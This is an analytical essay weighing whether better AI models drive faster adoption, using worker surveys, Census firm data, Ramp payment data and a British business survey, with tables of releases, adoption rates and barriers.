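Existing customers multiplied their spending on AI in 2026. The closest thing to a direct test of the two accounts is whether better models also bring in people and firms that had not been using AI. Adoption should grow faster after models improve if capability drives it, but its growth should not change much if organisations set the speed.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index roughly measures how much models improved. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174. This jump was above the trend, since five points would have taken about four months at the earlier pace.

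For most of the period, capability rose fairly steadily. That limits the test, because both accounts would predict a steady rise in adoption when models improve at a constant speed. Only a change in the pace of either capability or adoption can distinguish the two accounts.

### Use at work after major releases

In Bick and colleagues' RPS series, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by 1.7, 2.3, 2.3, 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points in successive quarters from early 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. A straight line rising 2.5 points a quarter passes within 0.6 points of every survey wave from November 2024 on.

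The table sets some well-known releases beside the first wave that clearly came after them.

| Release | Date | First RPS wave clearly after it | Rise since the wave before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version | February 2025 | May 2025 | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3.4 points |
| Gemini 3 and Claude Cowork | November 2025 and January 2026 | February 2026 | 2.7 points |
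| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | November 2026 | Not yet published |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | February 2027 | |

The three quarters with figures in the table average 2.8 points, and the other three average 1.9. This difference doesn't prove that releases speed up adoption, because it depends on which releases the table includes. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 and Claude 4 in May 2025, and including them would add two of the slower quarters. Companies released strong models so often in these years that hardly any quarter can serve as a comparison.

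The survey is also too small to detect a modest response to a model release. Chance can move a quarterly change by about 2.2 points, so a release would have to nearly double the usual gain to stand out from noise. The RPS gives good evidence against a dramatic surge after any one release in this period, but it can't rule out that GPT-5 led a few hundred thousand extra workers to start using AI.

A poll repeated before and after GPT-5's launch also found little change in AI use. Blue Rose Research asked Americans three times in 2025 how often they used AI tools, and Epoch AI adjusted the answers to represent registered voters. The share using AI at least once or twice a week was 36.5% in June and July, 37.0% from mid-July through August, and 38.9% in November, which Epoch AI calls essentially flat.

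One reason may be that typical users don't need what the new models are better at. In Epoch AI's late-2025 poll, 58% of past-week users had used AI to look something up, and only 18% for technical tasks. Developers mostly advertise gains in coding, hard mathematics and long autonomous work. Epoch AI notes that models that are good at these tasks also tend to be good at finding information, so ordinary users may still benefit. But 2024 models were probably already good enough for people with simple requests, such as a recipe.

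### The acceleration among firms in mid-2026

Adoption did speed up in the Census Bureau's survey of firms, the BTOS. According to the estimates that Kent Applied lists, the share of firms using AI rose 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to May 3, 2026, from 17.3% to 19.5%, and 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks, to 24.6%. Weekly growth was about two and a half times as fast in the second period.

This comparison exaggerates the change because the estimate for May 3 was unusually low. If the periods are divided at April 5 instead, growth in the second was only about one and a half times as fast as in the first. Averaging six surveys at a time is safer because each average then covers the Bureau's whole rotating sample once.

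| Six surveys, by end of period covered | Average share of firms using AI | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 to January 25 | 17.9% | | |
| February 8 to April 19 | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| May 3 to July 12 | 20.8% | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| July 26 to October 4 | 23.3% | 2.5 | 0.15 |

The acceleration still appears, but it looks gradual, with no sudden break in May. It also appears on the log-odds scale, so the natural steepening of an S-curve doesn't fully explain it.

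Noise is unlikely to explain the 1.5-point difference between the first and last rises. With about 20,000 responses per survey, chance would normally shift that difference by around half a point. The survey's weighting increases the likely shift, but probably not enough to explain the difference. All six panels of businesses also show a larger rise in the second step than in the first.

A change in the sample is harder to rule out. The Bureau draws a new sample each year, so it may have replaced the sample in the summer of 2026, as it did in July 2025. If the new firms were more likely to use AI, they would have raised the later estimates. But growth had already picked up by June, and the estimates for late June and July were nearly flat at 21.7%, 21.5% and 21.8%, whereas an abrupt switch to such firms would have produced a jump.

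Nobody can check for seasonality yet, because the question about "any business function" is barely a year old. Firms may put off new software in winter, when they are closing their accounts. A second winter of data would help, although the Bureau's new term "Super Intelligence" will make the two winters harder to compare.

Peer pressure fits the pattern across firm sizes fairly well, because small firms' use of AI rose clearly only after May. According to the Census Bureau, less than 20% of the smallest firms, those with up to four workers, used AI in the spring, compared with 23.3% in Willison's October average. Nearly all firms are small, so most of the national acceleration must have come from them. A small accountancy practice may start using AI because a competitor has, or because its bookkeeping software now includes it.

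Better agents could also have persuaded these firms to adopt AI, by doing jobs that a chatbot could not. If so, one might expect the strongest early response in software and finance, where agents have the most uses. The Census Bureau found no significant change in either the information or the finance sector between December and May. Adoption in health care and social assistance, a heavily regulated sector, grew at nearly the same pace as in the whole economy, with its 12-week averages rising by 0.2, then 1.8, then 2.3 points. A cause that affected many kinds of business at once seems more likely than a breakthrough in one kind of work.

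The capability index also did not start rising faster before November, so a simple rule that faster progress means faster adoption would not have predicted the acceleration in adoption. A pace-first reader can answer that adoption speeds up when models cross a threshold, such as agents becoming reliable enough for a small business to trust. That may be right, but someone who picks the threshold after the fact can explain almost any adoption curve.

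Other sources have so far shown little sign of a similar change. Ramp's index of paying customers rose by about 0.9 points a month from October to December 2025 and about 1.0 a month from then until September 2026. Gallup's figure for daily use at work rose by only one point between the second quarter and August. But both cover many people and firms that were already ahead of the average small business, so they might miss a late surge in adoption among those that were behind.

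The explanations make different predictions that researchers could test:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Better agents | New adopters begin with tasks that earlier models failed, and growth rises soon after the larger releases |
| Peer pressure | Firms adopt after their competitors or customers do, whatever the date of the latest release |
| Seasonality | Growth falls back in the winter of 2026–27 and recovers in spring |
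| A change in the sample | The acceleration shrinks when researchers follow the same firms over time |
| Noise | Later surveys return to the slower pace, and no other source shows the acceleration |

The Census Bureau already has each firm's answers, so it can track the same firms over time. Asking them again about particular functions and tasks, as it did in the winter supplement, would be the best check on the agents explanation.

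### What firms had planned

Until the middle of 2026, firms' plans for the next six months predicted their later use of AI well. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb faster in August 2024, and that actual use did the same at the beginning of 2025.

In November 2025, firms expected AI use to rise by about 4 percentage points over six months. By mid-May, it had risen by 3.3 points. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reported that firms expected a usage rate of 22%, which was also close to the actual rate in July.

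The firms answered between November and February, so late spring and summer is the fairer comparison for the 22%. A summary of the same research dates it to autumn 2026, which would make the firms appear too cautious, since October's figure was 24.6%.

After that, firms' plans predicted their AI use less well. From December to May, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. By October 4, less than six months after the last of those answers, actual use was already above that range. Several hundred thousand owners had changed their minds, and something they had not foreseen, such as a useful new product, a price cut or a competitor's example, may have persuaded some of them.

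This evidence counts slightly against the view that every firm adopts AI only after a long planning process. That view fits a bank or a hospital better than a shop with three employees, whose owner can start using AI with little planning. The evidence doesn't show whether such owners were responding to better models.

### Changing supplier is easier than starting

Ramp's payment data contain much clearer signs of a response to better products. According to the FRED Blog's description of the index by provider, OpenAI's share of paying businesses surged in early 2023 and kept rising through most of 2025, then levelled off. Anthropic's share grew steadily from 2024, accelerated sharply in early 2026, and by October was the largest of the providers that Ramp tracks, while xAI's remained far behind.

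Over the same months, the share of Ramp's customers paying for any AI kept rising by about one percentage point a month. So firms' choice of supplier changed a great deal without much change in how fast overall adoption grew. Switching takes little reorganisation, as with the developers who moved to newer models on OpenRouter, because a firm that already pays for AI mainly has to buy another subscription.

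Businesses may pay both companies at once, so Anthropic can gain customers without OpenAI losing any. Some of Anthropic's new customers may have been buying AI for the first time. Ramp could settle this by reporting how many of each provider's new customers had never paid for AI before. Firms may also have chosen Anthropic for its coding tools, prices or sales staff, so the shift measures the appeal of the whole product, not only the model.

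Individuals seem to behave similarly. According to Epoch AI, the average time Gemini users spent in the app each day rose by about 120% between March and November 2025, to 11 minutes, while ChatGPT users' time rose by only 6%, to 17 minutes. Gemini's monthly user count was also growing much faster. Yet weekly use of AI tools among American voters was nearly flat in the second half of that period.

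These results support a narrower version of the pace-first claim. Model quality matters a good deal to people who already use generative AI, and it affects which company they pay. Its effect on people who haven't started using generative AI is much harder to find.

### What British firms say about AI

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) reports a telephone survey of a representative sample of 3,503 British businesses, conducted between January 7 and April 21, 2026. Researchers then held 50 longer interviews and wrote case studies of seven adopters, including a hotel, a coach company and a small fashion retailer. This was the second such survey, and the first covered 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group.

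The share of businesses using at least one AI technology doubled in a year, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The results come partly from an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings group that is building AI software for property management.

| Position on AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using it | 16% | 32% |
| Planning to introduce it | 5% | 6% |
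| No current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Not relevant to the organisation | 51% | 38% |

Sampling error for samples of this size is normally less than two points, so the increase is far too large to be due to chance. But it is faster than other evidence suggests. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that AI use among businesses with ten or more employees rose from 12% to 35% in about three years, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). That is about 0.46 a year on the log-odds scale, close to the American pace of about 0.5. The increase in the government survey works out to 0.90 a year. British adoption may have sped up in the last year, or more respondents may now recognise that tools they already used are AI.

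AI use was highest in information and communication (61%) and real estate (45%), followed by finance and business services, both at 39%. Among larger firms it was 52%. Most AI use involved fairly simple tools, particularly for generating text. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 81% named administration as an area for its use, 71% named marketing and 66% named IT.

Half of the adopters said AI had raised their productivity, but they described the gain as modest. Of all adopters, 24% reported lower costs, 9% reported higher costs, and 64% had seen no immediate financial effect. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. The average adopter in the statistics office's survey used 1.6 AI tools.

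The most common barrier was a lack of skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could be used for, which affected 67% of adopters and 78% of those planning to adopt. Among non-adopters, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. These doubts were reasonable, since most adopters had seen no financial effect. Even so, 65% of businesses using or planning to use AI expected to increase their AI budgets.

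### Which barriers could a better model remove?

The American answers resemble the British ones. The BTOS supplement asked businesses why they were not using AI, and the NC Department of Commerce published the results for North Carolina. Of the businesses there that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, about 63% said it was not applicable to their operations. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next, according to the Independent Tribune, a local newspaper, and cost was a smaller obstacle.

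"Not applicable" can mean several things. A roofer may be right that no chatbot can fix a roof. He may have tried one in 2023, received a bad estimate and never looked again, or he may never have thought of using it for invoices, which a model could have handled years ago. Better models might eventually remove the first obstacle with the help of robots, and would remove the second if he heard about them. The third obstacle is that he doesn't know what existing models can already do for him.

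Such opinions can change. In Britain, the share of firms answering "not relevant" fell by 13 points in a year. But the number of non-users also fell, and among those that remained, the share who considered AI irrelevant fell only from about 61% to 56%. It seems that firms with various objections took up AI, not mainly those that had thought it irrelevant.

The next table sorts the main barriers by whether better models could remove them. It is a judgement, and some rows could reasonably move.

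| Barrier | Could a better model remove it? | Why it might not be so simple |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | Largely | Some users must still check the work, whatever the error rate |
| No useful application | Sometimes | The firm may already have a use that nobody has noticed |
| No clear return | Sometimes | A firm may be unable to measure the gain, or competitors may force it to pass the gain on to customers |
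| Integration effort | In part | An agent that can learn a firm's software needs less help, but someone must still grant it access |
| Lack of skills | In part | Easier products need less training, but staff still have to learn when to trust them |
| Privacy and security | Seldom | The answer usually lies in contracts and where the data are kept |
| Law and liability | No | A better record could persuade lawmakers, but they would still have to act |
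| Customer trust | Not directly | Customers may relax after years of good results |
| Reorganisation | Seldom | A drop-in remote worker would make it less necessary |

The barriers that firms mentioned most often fall in the doubtful middle rows, and neither account explains them especially well. The diffusion-first account is right that many obstacles lie outside the model, but most small firms don't say that lawyers or regulators are stopping them. The pace-first account depends on better models making AI's uses obvious to people who can't currently think of any. GPT-5 showed that a better model can remove a narrow obstacle, since users no longer had to choose a thinking model.

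People's stated reasons are also only a rough guide to what would change their behaviour. A manager who has never used AI can't know whether it is good enough for her work, and "no business case" is an easier answer than "I haven't looked into it". Researchers could get more convincing evidence from a trial that gave similar non-adopting firms either an older model or the newest one, with the same price, training and design, and counted how many were still using it six months later. Any difference would come from the model. If training, tested the same way, raised adoption more than the newer model did, that would favour the diffusion-first account.

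### The models of November 2026

The releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra offer the best chance so far to test whether a jump in capability speeds up adoption, but the surveys do not yet cover the period since then.

| Source | Latest period covered |
|---|---|
| BTOS, in Kent Applied's list | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| Ramp | October 2026 |
| Gallup | August 2026 |
| RPS | May 2026 |
| British government survey | April 2026 |

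All these periods ended before Fable 5.2 came out on November 9. The next BTOS estimate, for the two weeks to November 15, overlaps with only the model's first week on sale. Because the Bureau contacts each business every 12 weeks, it will not have a full round of answers about the weeks after the release until February 2027. The British government took the longest to publish, releasing its report on October 29, more than six months after the last telephone interview.

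Firms also need time to respond to a new model. A firm that heard about Fable 5.2 in November may have to wait for a new budget, a security review or the end of an existing contract, so if adoption has not changed by February, the response may be late. If adoption has risen, a pace-first reader might credit Fable 5.2 for an increase caused by a model from the previous spring. This mistake is easy to make because models are released every few months, so any acceleration will come a plausible interval after one of them.

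Supporters of each account could avoid this by stating beforehand how large an effect they expect and after what delay. In the last full round of the BTOS, adoption rose 2.5 points in 12 weeks, and the survey is large enough to detect a change of about a point in that pace. A pace-first forecaster might predict a rise of at least 4 points in some 12-week period before the end of 2027. The forecaster would also need to say in advance how to treat a price cut or a new product launch in the same weeks.
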